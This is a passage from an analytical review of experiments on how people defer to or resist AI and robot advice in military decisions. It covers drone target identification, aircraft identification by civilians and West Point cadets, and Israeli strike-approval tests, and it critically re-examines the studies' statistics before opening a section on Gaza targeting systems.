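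When the robot agreed, people who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident in both experiments, even though its advice was random. If an analyst records her confidence in a target after the software has agreed with her, part of that confidence comes from the software, so it is not fully separate evidence.

Participants also deferred to the robot more often if they thought it was intelligent. In Experiment 2 they rated its ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, and the further a participant rated the robot above themselves, the more often they deferred to it. Holbrook and colleagues infer that people trusted the robot's competence and were not merely obeying it or trying to fit in. That is plausible, but participants gave these ratings after the task, when someone who had just deferred to the robot six times had a reason to rate it highly.

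### Whether yielding was irrational

The participants did not know the advice was random, so their choices have to be judged by what they could reasonably have believed, not as if they should have known to ignore it.

Let $a$ be the chance that a participant's first answer is right and $b$ the chance that the robot is right, and suppose that their errors are independent. Once they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the participant is

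$$\frac{a(1-b)}{a(1-b) + (1-a)b}$$

This is above one half only if $a$ is greater than $b$. If a participant is right 72% of the time and believes that the robot is right 90% of the time, then when the robot disagrees with her, she should put her chance of being right at about 22% and switch. If she thought the robot was guessing, her chance would stay at 72%.

It was reasonable for participants to believe the robot was good at the task. The researchers had introduced it as a partner, and it agreed with the participant on the practice trial. The task also seemed to suit a machine, since a camera with a memory should easily recall which mark a photograph carried.

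But the robot then disagreed half the time, and Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants might have inferred from this that it was faulty. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, explain how such an inference can work. When two independent judges with accuracies $a$ and $b$ choose between two options, they agree at a rate of $ab + (1-a)(1-b)$, so a person who is usually right can estimate an adviser's accuracy from how often they agree, without learning the correct answers. Disagreement is most informative when she is sure of her own answer. In their experiments, people judging which of two boxes held more dots learned to tell better advisers from worse ones without feedback, provided the advisers' errors were independent of the participants' errors.

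Twelve trials gave Holbrook's participants little evidence about the robot's accuracy. Someone who is right 72% of the time should expect a robot with 90% accuracy to agree with her about eight times in twelve. The robot in the study agreed six times. A 90% robot would agree six times or fewer in about one run in six, so six agreements are only weak evidence that the robot was less accurate than that. Most participants probably did not know that they were right 72% of the time, because their average confidence was only 55. The scale did not ask for a probability, but a participant who thought she was right 55% of the time should expect a 90% robot to agree with her between six and seven times, so six agreements would have looked normal to her.

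The participants trusted the robot far more than it deserved, but the experiment gave them little chance to discover this, so "overtrust" describes the result better than their reasoning. An analyst who forms her own view on hundreds of targets would have much better evidence of the software's reliability just from how often it agreed with her, unless the two tend to make the same mistakes. Pescetelli and Yeung found that shared errors distort trust, because people mistake agreement on a wrong answer for confirmation.

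The decision to fire is harder to defend. People who had just switched were still only about 50% confident, well short of the reasonable certainty that NATO doctrine requires before a strike. The experiment made them choose immediately between two actions that they believed could both kill civilians. A real reviewer with so little confidence could refuse or ask for another look.

### How far the task is from reviewing a target

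Holbrook and colleagues say their task does not resemble real military target identification, and they call for studies of people with relevant expertise. None of their participants took part as trained targeting staff. Training might make people better at the task or quicker to notice a bad adviser, but an experiment on students cannot measure either effect.

Participants could not look at the marked photograph again, so their memory was the only evidence they had. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was in a similar position, with a symbol on a screen and little to check it against. By contrast, an analyst looking at a warehouse can usually reopen the drone video. In Kahn and colleagues' aircraft-identification experiments, people could also check their answers, because the identifying features were mostly visible.

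The researchers also set the difficulty deliberately, testing the images beforehand so that people would be unsure enough to have a reason to defer to the robot but confident enough to have a reason to resist. Holbrook described the resulting task as "doable but hard", according to UC Merced. Easier images would presumably have produced fewer reversals, so the 58.3% figure applies to this level of difficulty and shouldn't be used as an estimate for a targeting cell.

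In some ways the experiment was less demanding than real work. Participants could take as long as they liked over each answer, and Holbrook and colleagues concede that the task was not particularly stressful. Participants also gave an initial answer before hearing any advice, which some designers propose as a remedy for overreliance. Yet when the robot disagreed with a correct answer, they changed it about half the time.

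It is mildly reassuring that people were more willing to abandon an "enemy" answer than an "ally" answer, with odds of reversal about 1.6 times as high in both experiments. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may be harder to persuade into harming someone than out of it. Targeting software mostly proposes targets, so it pushes in the direction that people resisted more. But that resistance may not carry over to analysts, because participants who called a building "ally" had already committed themselves to sparing it, and an analyst who opens a file marked "rocket store" has made no such commitment.

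### Later tests

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of these experiments. Holbrook's laboratory has moved on to studying emergencies in virtual reality. UC Merced's *How I AI* describes one study in which over half of participants delayed leaving because a robot told them to stay, but it gives no sample size or data.

The original experiments had no human adviser, so they cannot show whether people yielded because the advice came from a machine or simply because it contradicted them. Two other studies address this gap.

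Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a command-and-control exercise. Each cadet then faced an imaginary war in which saving soldiers meant sacrificing civilians. The adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which also sacrificed every civilian. Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer after the advice, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. When the adviser then recommended the opposite, 28 of those 30 changed again. Cadets with the robot often questioned its moral authority in their written explanations, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." The groups were small, and the study could not measure accuracy because the dilemma had no correct answer. Still, these future officers changed their judgements about civilian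 deaths at a similar rate whether the advice came from a robot or a human.

A larger study, *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026), measured how accurately 295 people online judged whether 80 faces were real or synthetic. Each face came with guidance, supposedly from other people or from AI, that was right half the time. Participants scored 66%, against 67% for an earlier group without guidance, and the supposed source made no significant difference. On average, they followed correct guidance on 30.3 faces out of 40 and incorrect guidance on 17.3 out of 40. Pearson and colleagues conclude that people used the guidance strategically.

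That conclusion goes too far. Someone who ignored the guidance and was right 67% of the time would still match correct guidance on about 27 faces and incorrect guidance on about 13. The guidance led people to agree with it on about four more faces than that in each case, so the gains and losses cancelled out.

The effect was still far weaker than in the drone task. With wrong guidance, these participants lost about 15% of the answers they would otherwise have got right, while Holbrook's participants lost about 53% when the robot wrongly disagreed with them. The studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but the people judging faces could see the face while reading the guidance, and the guidance was not a reply disputing their answer.

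## Aircraft identification with AI advice: the public in nine countries and West Point cadets

Two linked experiments asked people to identify military aircraft, a task closer to a soldier's work than judging faces. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries. *What is Human in Judgment?*, by Kahn and colleagues, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets followed wrong advice from an AI less than half as often as comparable civilians. The study also reports that they rejected correct advice about as often as civilians, but that figure probably includes many people who agreed with the advice from the start.

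### The task

Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They practised on five clear images with no time limit, and found out after each one whether they were right.

Participants then completed ten test rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds for each answer. In the five easier rounds, the researchers partly hid the features, so a careful participant could still work out the answer from the guide. In the five harder rounds, they hid one feature completely, so participants could not check the advice by eye.

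After each answer, a supposed team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, gave an opinion. Participants read that this adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions or was still being tested and trained. They then saw their first answer again and could keep or change it. In about one round in nine, they were instead told that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood.

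The choice of adviser and whether the advice was right were both random, so advice was right about half the time, regardless of who gave it or how well tested it was said to be. Such advice contradicts about half of all first answers, no matter how good the participant is.

### Switching and knowledge of AI

In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Horowitz and Kahn surveyed people in Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United States. The samples represented all adults, except in Russia and China, where they represented only urban adults.

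People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. The advice contradicted them in only about half of those rounds, so they changed their answer in up to 46% of disagreements. In the first of the drone experiments with random robot advice, participants did so in 58% of disagreements.

Horowitz and Kahn expected to find something like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. They predicted that people who knew nothing about AI would be wary of it, people who knew a little would trust it too much, and people who knew a lot would understand its limits. To test this, they built an index of "AI background" that combined knowledge (two quiz questions), familiarity (questions about where people had come across AI) and experience (questions about programming and using AI products).

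| Chance of switching after AI advice | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

These are predictions from a statistical model that holds other characteristics at their averages. They follow the pattern that Horowitz and Kahn expected, which the two describe as slight aversion to AI among the least experienced, automation bias among people with a little background, and a levelling off among the most experienced.

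Those names go beyond what the experiment measured. The model treats all changes of answer alike, whether the participant corrected a mistake or abandoned a right answer. Whether 20% is too little switching and 25% too much depends on how accurate the advice was. This advice was no more accurate than a coin toss, so its accuracy gave even the supposedly averse group no reason to switch more. The model also covers only advice from an AI. If people with a little background also switched more often on the advice of human analysts, the curve would describe openness to advice in general.

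The evidence is thinnest at the top of the scale. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both quiz questions correctly, and about three-quarters of the sample scored below 0.31 on the combined index, which can run from 0 to 1. In the model, a person's index score $x$ changes the log-odds of switching by

$$1.289x - 1.547x^2$$

This formula peaks at a score of about 0.42. It gives the reported 16% only at a score of 1, but the highest score in the summary statistics is 0.86. At that score the formula gives about 19%, almost the same as for someone with no background. The data therefore support a modest rise in switching followed by some decline, but they don't show that experts switch less than novices.

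Horowitz and Kahn also looked at people who had scored below 60% in practice, and counted how often they switched from a wrong answer to a right one or the reverse. The share of these switches that were improvements rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. Knowledge of AI may therefore have helped weaker participants judge when to accept advice. However, this measure leaves out the corrections that people refused.

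Research on other tasks does not settle whether knowing more about AI protects people from following bad advice. In *Bias in the Loop*, an experiment on people reviewing AI-generated suggestions, attitude mattered more than demographic factors, and sceptics caught more errors than people who favoured automation. RealKM's *AI is changing the Dunning-Kruger Effect* (2025) reports a study in which people with higher AI literacy were more likely to overestimate their own competence. This is a different mistake from following bad advice, but it gives reason to doubt that the most knowledgeable people are always the best calibrated.

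### Cadets against civilians

Kahn and colleagues surveyed the cadets in May 2025. They recruited them through a compulsory international relations course, so the sample was not limited to students interested in technology. Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 completed the survey, in return for a bonus worth 0.1% of the course's points. The researchers compared them with the 702 people in the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

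To measure mistakes, they used only the easier rounds with AI advice, because participants could check the answer in those rounds.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds analysed | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Predicted rate of following, when the advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The first three rows include rounds with right advice and rounds with wrong advice. Nobody can follow wrong advice in a round where the advice is right, so the 9.0% and 3.9% are only about half as high as they would be without those rounds. The last row excludes them, which makes it a more useful measure of how often people follow the AI when it is wrong. Its figures come from a regression, a model that estimates the difference between the groups while adjusting for other characteristics. The uncertainty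 is considerable because the cadets made only 20 such errors in total, but the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap (4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public).

Cadets also changed their answers less often overall. The paper reports switching rates of 23% for the public and 14% for cadets in its summary statistics, but 11.6% and 6.5% in its text, and does not reconcile them. In both sets, cadets switched about 60% as often as the public, so this comparison is more reliable than the rates themselves.

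The cadets switched more often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5% of rounds) than when testing was described as still going on (4.6%). They switched about as often with an AI adviser (6.5%) as with a human one (6.1%). The matched civilians barely reacted to the description of testing, switching in 11.7% of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and 11.4% when testing was described as still going on.

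Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of "justified confidence", meaning that a user's expectations of a system match its real accuracy. Asking how well a system has been tested is a good habit, but it could not improve the cadets' accuracy in this experiment because an adviser described as well tested was wrong as often as one described as untested. The result shows that the cadets took the description seriously, which helps only if the description is true. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War gave its crews a reason to trust it in 2003. A cadet who relies on a system's record could be misled in the same way if the tests did not cover the conditions she faces.

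### What the aversion rates count

The way Kahn and colleagues appear to have counted casts doubt on their conclusion that whatever protected the cadets from wrong advice did not make them more willing to accept correct advice. The conclusion rests on the similar aversion rates, 45.1% and 44.4%, which seem to show that cadets are as reluctant as civilians to take good advice.

A round counted as algorithm aversion when the AI was right and the participant did not follow it, and following meant switching to match the advice. Suppose a cadet correctly answers "enemy", the AI agrees and she keeps her answer. She has not switched, so she counts as averse to advice she agreed with.

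The paper says that the researchers selected rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer, which would exclude her. The number of rounds suggests that they did not apply this filter to the totals. There were five easier rounds, and four of the nine equally likely conditions involved an AI, so the expected number of easier rounds with AI advice is

$$702 \times 5 \times \tfrac{4}{9} = 1{,}560 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 236 \times 5 \times \tfrac{4}{9} \approx 524$$

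for the public and the cadets. The paper has 1,592 and 516. If it had counted only disagreements, the totals should have been about half as large.

The paper says it used only disagreements from the easier rounds, and the error counts support that, although disagreements from all ten rounds could produce the same totals. If half of the advice was wrong, the public followed the wrong advice in 143 of 796 rounds (18.0%) and the cadets in 20 of 258 (7.8%). These rates almost match the regression's predictions of 18.2% and 8.3% for wrong advice in the easier rounds. The paper's online appendix gives no coding rule that would confirm or rule out this explanation, so it is an inference from the numbers.

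If the inference is right, a participant who identified every aircraft correctly would score about 50% for aversion, because about half of the advice would be correct and she would never need to switch. So would someone who kept every answer, right or wrong. Both groups scored close to 45% because correct advice seldom led anyone to switch, either because people refused it or did not need it. This would also explain the paper's finding that aversion was much more common than automation bias.

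Researchers who study reliance usually avoid this problem by leaving out cases in which a person's first answer already matches the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) warns that such cases cannot show whether the person relied on the advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) likewise limits its measure of appropriate reliance to initial disagreements. Both papers use the share of wrong first answers that people correct when the advice is right and the share of right first answers that they keep when the advice is wrong.

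Calculating these rates requires knowing how accurate the first answers were. Cadets got 77% of the practice images right and the public got 52%, which gives a rough estimate. The calculation assumes that each group's first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as its practice answers, and that exactly half of the advice was right.

| Estimate from practice scores | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
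| Wrong first answers that met correct advice | 382 | 59 |
| Of these, corrected | 78 (20%) | 29 (49%) |
| Right first answers that met wrong advice | 414 | 199 |
| Of these, abandoned | 143 (35%) | 20 (10%) |

On these assumptions cadets were much better than civilians at accepting good advice as well as at resisting bad advice.

The estimate for corrections is uncertain. Chance could easily have given the cadets 11 more or 11 fewer rounds with correct advice, which would move their correction rate to about two-thirds or one-third. Time pressure may also have made their first answers worse than in the practice rounds. If only 65% of those answers were right, the cadets accepted about a third of the corrections they needed. The public's first answers may have been better than in the practice rounds, since otherwise the table implies that civilians abandoned right answers more readily than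 wrong ones. At 65% accuracy, they would have corrected 28% of their wrong answers and abandoned 28% of their right ones. These estimates don't prove that cadets accept good advice more readily than the public, but the published aversion rates are not good evidence against it.

People may also refuse correct advice from an AI for reasons other than its coming from an algorithm. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, lists people's belief in their own ability as one reason they do not use a system. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

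The study design allows a more direct test of aversion to algorithms, because human analysts gave the same advice as the AI in the same words. Cadets switched their answers slightly more often for the AI, whereas a dislike of algorithms as such should have made them switch less often. The difference was too small to mean much. The matched civilians also switched slightly more often for the AI (12.1%, against 11.1% for the human). In the full nine-country sample, people preferred the human when both advisers were well tested and the AI when both were still in testing. These rates combine right and wrong advice, but they show little sign of a general aversion to machines.

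### Whether training explains the gap

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training makes appropriate use of AI more likely, but they say they cannot prove it. Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), presents the result as an effect of training without this caveat.

The explanation is plausible. All cadets learn the basics of working with AI, including those who study English or political science. The academy's theme for the academic year of the survey was "The Human and the Machine." Cadets also expect to use AI systems in combat, which gives them a reason to learn when the systems fail. But nobody randomly assigned students to West Point or to more AI training there, and the cadets differed from the public in several other ways.

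The cadets were better at the task. The civilians' score of 52% on a choice between two answers is barely better than guessing, even though the practice images were clear and participants could take as long as they liked. Some civilians may not have understood the task or tried hard at it. As in the drone experiments, switching to the AI's answer can be reasonable for someone who is unsure, which may explain part of what the study calls automation bias among the public.

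But skill probably explains only part of the gap. In Horowitz and Kahn's large sample, each additional correct practice answer reduced switching after AI advice by about 1.1 percentage points. The cadets got about 1.25 more of the five practice images right than the civilians did, which would reduce their switching by only about 1.4 points. The difference in switching in the summary statistics is nine points.

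After Kahn and colleagues' regression adjusted for practice scores, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex, cadets' odds of following wrong advice were still about 61% lower than the public's. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 19% to 81% lower, but does not include zero. This is the strongest evidence that something about the cadets, beyond the characteristics measured, made them harder to mislead.

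The regression adjusts imperfectly for skill because it seems to include rounds in which the wrong advice matched a wrong first answer. Skilled participants are right more often, so wrong advice contradicts their first answer more often and gives them more chances to be misled. But they are also less likely to switch to the wrong answer when this happens. These opposing effects may explain why practice scores had no detectable effect in the regression.

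Knowledge of AI could be the missing factor, since the cadets' average AI background score was 0.41 and the matched public's was 0.25. Kahn and colleagues place the cadets further along the Dunning-Kruger curve, towards the well-calibrated end. But switching peaks at about 0.42 on the fitted curve from the 2022 survey, so cadets should have switched at least as often as the public. The survey's unadjusted averages peak at around 0.2, which fits the explanation better. The two studies also weighted the parts of the AI background index differently, so their scores are only roughly comparable. The cadet study's regression showed no detectable link between AI background and following wrong advice, but it tested only for a straight-line relationship and could have missed a curve. If West Point did make the difference, general military training or habits of careful work may have mattered more than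 lessons about AI.

Another possible explanation is that the cadets tried harder. They volunteered, and fewer than half of those invited finished the survey. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was weak or absent when experts did tasks from their own work. The evidence of bias was stronger among paid online participants who had no stake in the answer. Cadets had a professional reason to care about telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones, and most civilians did not. The cadets' bonus was for finishing, not for accuracy, so money is unlikely to have made them more careful. In *Bias in the Loop*, a bonus payment had no meaningful effect on how well people caught errors. Professional pride might affect people differently, but neither aircraft study measured it.

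The surveys were also three years apart. Kahn and colleagues argue that the delay matters little because identifying an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology and most people still knew little about AI in 2025. But they also attribute some of the cadets' higher AI scores to the spread of AI tools since 2022. Under their theory, more exposure could make a complete novice switch more often and a better-informed person switch less often, so the delay could have biased the comparison in either direction. The civilians also came from nine countries, while the cadets were training for the US Army, and the regression does not adjust for nationality.

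Testing the same cadets when they arrive at West Point and again when they graduate would help to separate the effects of the academy's training from those of its admissions. Testing other American students in the same years would show how much of any change was not specific to cadets. Even a clear effect of training might not extend to the rest of the army. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' preparation is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

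### Errors the experiments could not show

Both studies measured commission errors but could not measure omission errors, because participants had no chance to reconsider when they received no advice. Cadets who are good at rejecting a false "enemy" label might still overlook an aircraft, or a family in a barn, that the software failed to report.

Kahn and colleagues also considered the opposite prediction, that officers would rely on AI more than civilians because fast-moving combat pushes them to delegate. Their results are only weak evidence against it. The cadets had a few seconds for each aircraft, but they were answering a survey that took about 12 minutes, and their mistakes harmed nobody. They had not yet served as officers, worked a long shift with the same system or had a commander waiting for an answer.

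## A replica targeting system tested on Israeli military personnel

The West Point cadets identified aircraft but were not asked to approve an attack. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, reports an experiment in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel decided whether to approve a strike. The experiment used a replica of a DSS from real military targeting. Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from the software than when it came from human intelligence officers, the opposite of what many critics of these systems would predict.

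### The two experiments

The researchers reconstructed the system's interface and functions, then gave participants simulated strike decisions. The intelligence about each target came from either AI or human analysts. *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, a University of Haifa project description written before the results were available, left the outcome open. Participants might defer to AI because it seemed objective and efficient, or they might prefer human analysts because of AI's limitations and the difficulty of holding anyone accountable for its errors.

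The preference for human intelligence was strongest when a strike would cause high collateral damage, and it weakened when participants had more information. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that more detail eliminated the gap between the two groups, and that Shereshevsky and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias. The article's abstract, reproduced in Schneier's blog post *AI for Military Support* (2026), makes the weaker claim that "explainable AI" features reduce aversion. The weaker claim is safer because a gap too small to detect may still exist.

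A reader who commented on Schneier's post, citing the article's figures and tables, says that both experiments compared AI with human analysts, but only the second included explanatory data, with three pieces of source information for each strike. If so, the effect of the explanation comes from comparing two separate experiments, and any other difference between them could have contributed to it.

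The same reader lists personal traits linked to approving more strikes: being male, having conservative politics, and feeling more vengeful towards the adversary. Technological literacy was linked to how certain people felt about their decisions. None of these traits is evidence about a target, so two reviewers with the same file may decide differently because one is angrier at the enemy. The list gives no effect sizes, so it doesn't show whether vengefulness mattered more or less than the source of the intelligence.

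### What a comparison of two sources can show

The experiments varied the source of the intelligence, so they can show whether people treat a recommendation differently when it comes from software. The cadet study's aversion rates cannot show this because they probably included many people who agreed with the AI from the start.

But the experiments measured willingness to approve, which is different from the ability to catch wrong recommendations. If a share $p$ of recommendations is right, and a reviewer approves a share $c$ of the right ones and $w$ of the wrong ones, her overall approval rate is

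$$pc + (1-p)w$$

Suppose that 90% of recommendations are correct, and that reviewers approve 60% of both the correct and the incorrect ones when they come from human analysts. When the same recommendations come from software, reviewers approve 55% overall. The table shows two hypothetical ways to reach that 55%.

| What the reviewers do with the software's recommendations | Right ones approved | Wrong ones approved | All approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
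|---|---|---|---|---|
| Become stricter only with wrong ones | 60% | 10% | 55% | 1.8% |
| Become stricter only with right ones | 54.4% | 60% | 55% | 10.9% |

Both groups of reviewers show the same "aversion", but one has almost stopped approving wrong strikes, while the other does slightly worse than if it had approved everything.

The finding of no automation bias has a similar limit. It means only that participants did not defer to software more than to people, and someone can overrate a program's output while trusting a human colleague even more. For example, an officer who approves 95% of the files from intelligence staff and 85% of those from a program would appear averse to the program. But if 30% of the program's files are wrong, she is still approving at least half of the wrong ones.

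The word "aversion" may also be unfair to the participants. A person who believes that experienced intelligence officers make fewer mistakes than a program has a good reason to treat their reports differently. "Preference for Human, Not Algorithm Aversion", the title of a 2022 article by Carey Morewedge, describes the Israeli result more neutrally.

Even the effect of collateral damage could come from a mild and constant doubt about the software. Let $q$ be an officer's estimate of the chance that the intelligence is right, $V$ the value she places on destroying a real target and $H$ the weight she gives to the expected civilian harm. Suppose that she approves when

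$$qV > H$$

She sets $V$ at 10 and thinks that human analysts are right 90% of the time and the software 80%, so the expected value of a strike is 9 if the analysts recommend it and 8 if the software does. If $H$ is 2, she approves the strike in both cases. If $H$ is 8.5, she approves it when the analysts recommend it and rejects it when the software does. The law of proportionality doesn't reduce to this calculation, but the calculation shows that people need not dislike machines more when civilians are at risk, because the same small doubt changes more decisions when the case for a strike is close.

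The result counts against one version of the "moral buffer" that some scholars suspect software provides. If a program's recommendation made civilian deaths easier to accept, approval of the most harmful strikes should have been higher with the software, but it was lower. Perhaps a human intelligence officer is a better buffer because a colleague, unlike a program, can share the blame, but the comparison cannot separate that motive from ordinary doubts about accuracy.

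### Algorithm aversion when lives are at stake

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), who found that people wrongly avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. The Israeli personnel had little opportunity to see the system fail in a short series of simulated strikes, so they probably already had doubts about such systems or were reacting to the high stakes. Shereshevsky favours the second explanation, citing research suggesting that people are often reluctant to rely on machines in high-risk settings.

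Other research on military decisions suggests that the machine's level of authority also matters. Christopher Whyte ran two large crisis simulations with military and policy professionals, according to Virginia Commonwealth University's Wilder School. Some participants had no AI, some had AI as a decision aid, and some faced AI with authority to decide for itself. Participants hesitated, felt less certain and asked for more intelligence when AI was in charge, but behaved much as people do in a traditional crisis when it was a tactical aid. A targeting DSS is formally an aid, so on Whyte's evidence it should have provoked little resistance. The Israeli participants resisted anyway, perhaps because approving a strike that will kill civilians feels graver than taking advice in a simulated crisis.

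In an Australian experiment, trainee officers neither followed software nor turned against it. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes how 81 trainees at the Australian Defence Force Academy watched 12 filmed scenes of about 20 seconds each. Each trainee played a gunner covering colleagues from a shelter 500 metres away. A stranger appeared carrying a weapon, a camera or a phone, and the trainee could shoot by moving a crosshair and clicking. The rules allowed fire only after positive identification of hostile intent. Some scenes carried labels like those object-recognition software produces, and the labels were sometimes wrong.

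The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether trainees decided correctly. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees relied on what they could see for themselves, partly because the briefing had warned them that labels could be wrong. The researchers therefore question whether soldiers will take such tools into account at all.

That is a fair reading, but the trainees' eyes served them badly. In one set of scenes the stranger carried either a rifle or a camera. If the published estimates for the clearer footage come from a standard logit model, the log-odds of a correct decision were

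$$0.84 - 1.72x$$

where $x$ is $-1$ for a rifle and $1$ for a camera. This works out at about 93% correct decisions when the stranger had a rifle and only 29% when he had a camera, with the other features averaged. Taken at face value, the trainees shot most of the people who were carrying a camera. Accurate labels did not detectably help them. Ignoring the software protected these trainees from its mistakes, but it may also have cost them corrections that they badly needed.

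The experiment was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. The most precise estimates for the labels have a standard error of 0.21, so relative to the average scene, a correct label could have lowered the odds of a correct decision by about a third or raised them by half. Trainees could watch the stranger directly, so they needed advice less than an analyst who can judge a person's role only from phone records.

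### What officers say they trust

Researchers have also used surveys to study which kinds of AI officers would be willing to use. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. He used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge hypothetical systems with varying features so that the researcher can estimate how much each feature affects their judgements. He defined trust as the decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably.

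The officers trusted AI more when its purpose was non-lethal, when it was more precise, when people kept some control over it and when there was international oversight. They weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission. Officers who thought Congress should approve the use of AI trusted it more, possibly because they assumed it would then operate under outside supervision. Lushenko reports that senior British officers in a separate study relied on largely similar considerations.

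The lower trust in lethal uses fits the Israeli finding that people grow more cautious about software as the expected harm rises. However, the questions were about strategic deliberation, such as whether to use force abroad, not the approval of individual targets. Lushenko thinks the attitudes probably carry over to tactical decisions, because senior officers have to connect these levels. But he also cites research, including some of his own with Robert Sparrow, showing that military personnel distinguish between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room. That makes it risky to assume their trust carries over unchanged.

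Lushenko also says that his findings contradict earlier claims that military personnel defer uncritically to machines. The findings show that officers have conditions for trusting AI, but not whether they check those conditions when a recommendation arrives. An officer who prefers precise systems under human control may believe she is using one and accept its mistakes for that reason. Lushenko acknowledges that trust may amount to overreliance, and that people may adopt AI because others around them do.

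### Whether explanations improve judgement or only acceptance

Wood notes that both the ICRC and the US Department of Defense treat explainability as a key factor in responsible military AI. The Israeli result seems to support this view, since participants became less wary of the software once they could see some of the data behind its recommendations. Shandler and colleagues go further, writing in their abstract that explanations promote "more thoughtful evaluations" of the algorithm's recommendations.

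Higher approval is weak evidence that reviewers thought more. The program might support its "rocket store" label for the warehouse at the edge of the village with three facts: lorries arrived at night, two phones travelled with them, and the building resembles known rocket stores. All three could also be true of a farm at harvest time. They would give the reviewer reasons to approve the strike without helping her tell whether the building held rockets or grain. If one of the facts were that the comparison with known rocket stores rested on four old images, she would have a reason to refuse.

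An explanation lowers the share of approved strikes that are wrong only if it raises approval of right recommendations proportionally more than approval of wrong ones. In a hypothetical case, a system is right 90% of the time, and an explanation raises approval of right recommendations ($c$) from 50% to 70% and approval of wrong ones ($w$) from 20% to 40%. Reviewers approve more real targets and appear to have overcome their aversion, but the share of approved strikes that are wrong rises from 4.3% to 6.0%, and the number of wrong strikes doubles.

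To find out which kind of explanation the replica offered, an experimenter would have to mix right and wrong recommendations, show explanations for a random half, and count how often participants approved right and wrong ones with and without explanations. The closing of a gap between two sources cannot answer this, because it could mean that participants learned a recommendation was sound, which would improve their judgement, or that a list of facts reassured them, which would remove a useful suspicion.

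### The dispute over automation bias in targeting

Shereshevsky argues that the claim that reviewers will rubber-stamp AI recommendations "risks becoming conventional wisdom" because legal and ethical scholars repeat it so often, usually without evidence from targeting. He has a point. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, discusses press reports that people checked recommendations for less than a minute, and attributes this to what was probably a mix of automation bias, pressure to produce targets and fatigue. A short check could result from any of these. For example, an analyst may distrust the program but still confirm its output in 40 seconds because her commander expects a full list by noon.

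The experiment gives little reassurance about how people use these systems in war. Shereshevsky calls it a single study with clear limitations. A replica can copy a real system's screen, but participants in a simulation do not have a wartime workload or a commander demanding targets. They have not spent months seeing the program's recommendations approved, an experience that may wear down initial scepticism. People who know that researchers are studying them may also take more care, especially over civilian deaths.

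Lasting scepticism would not necessarily limit the number of strikes either. Shereshevsky worries more about volume, which he and the legal scholar Yuval Shany approach through theory rather than experiment. Armed forces may attack lawful targets but need not attack all of them, and for much of history they lacked the capacity to find them all. In his illustration, human analysts might identify a hundred lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could produce fifty a day, or 18,250 a year. Reviewers who distrusted the system enough to reject half of its recommendations would still approve 9,125, about ninety times as many as the analysts could have proposed.

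## Gospel and Lavender in Gaza: how closely people checked the recommendations

The fullest accounts of how people review such recommendations in wartime come from Gaza. On 7 October 2023, fighters led by Hamas, the armed group that ran the territory, killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted 240. Israel responded with heavy bombing. An Israeli intelligence officer later told journalists that he had spent about 20 seconds on each name he approved from a computer-generated list. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject such accounts and say that an analyst must examine every target independently.

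### What the two systems do

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other sites as targets. Dwoskin (2024) reported in the Washington Post article *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* that it draws on hundreds of algorithms that search intercepted messages, satellite images and social media for signs of tunnels, rockets and other military objects. Engineers trained one of them to spot a fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging for buried rockets. An analyst vets each proposal, and a senior officer adds those that pass to a "target bank".

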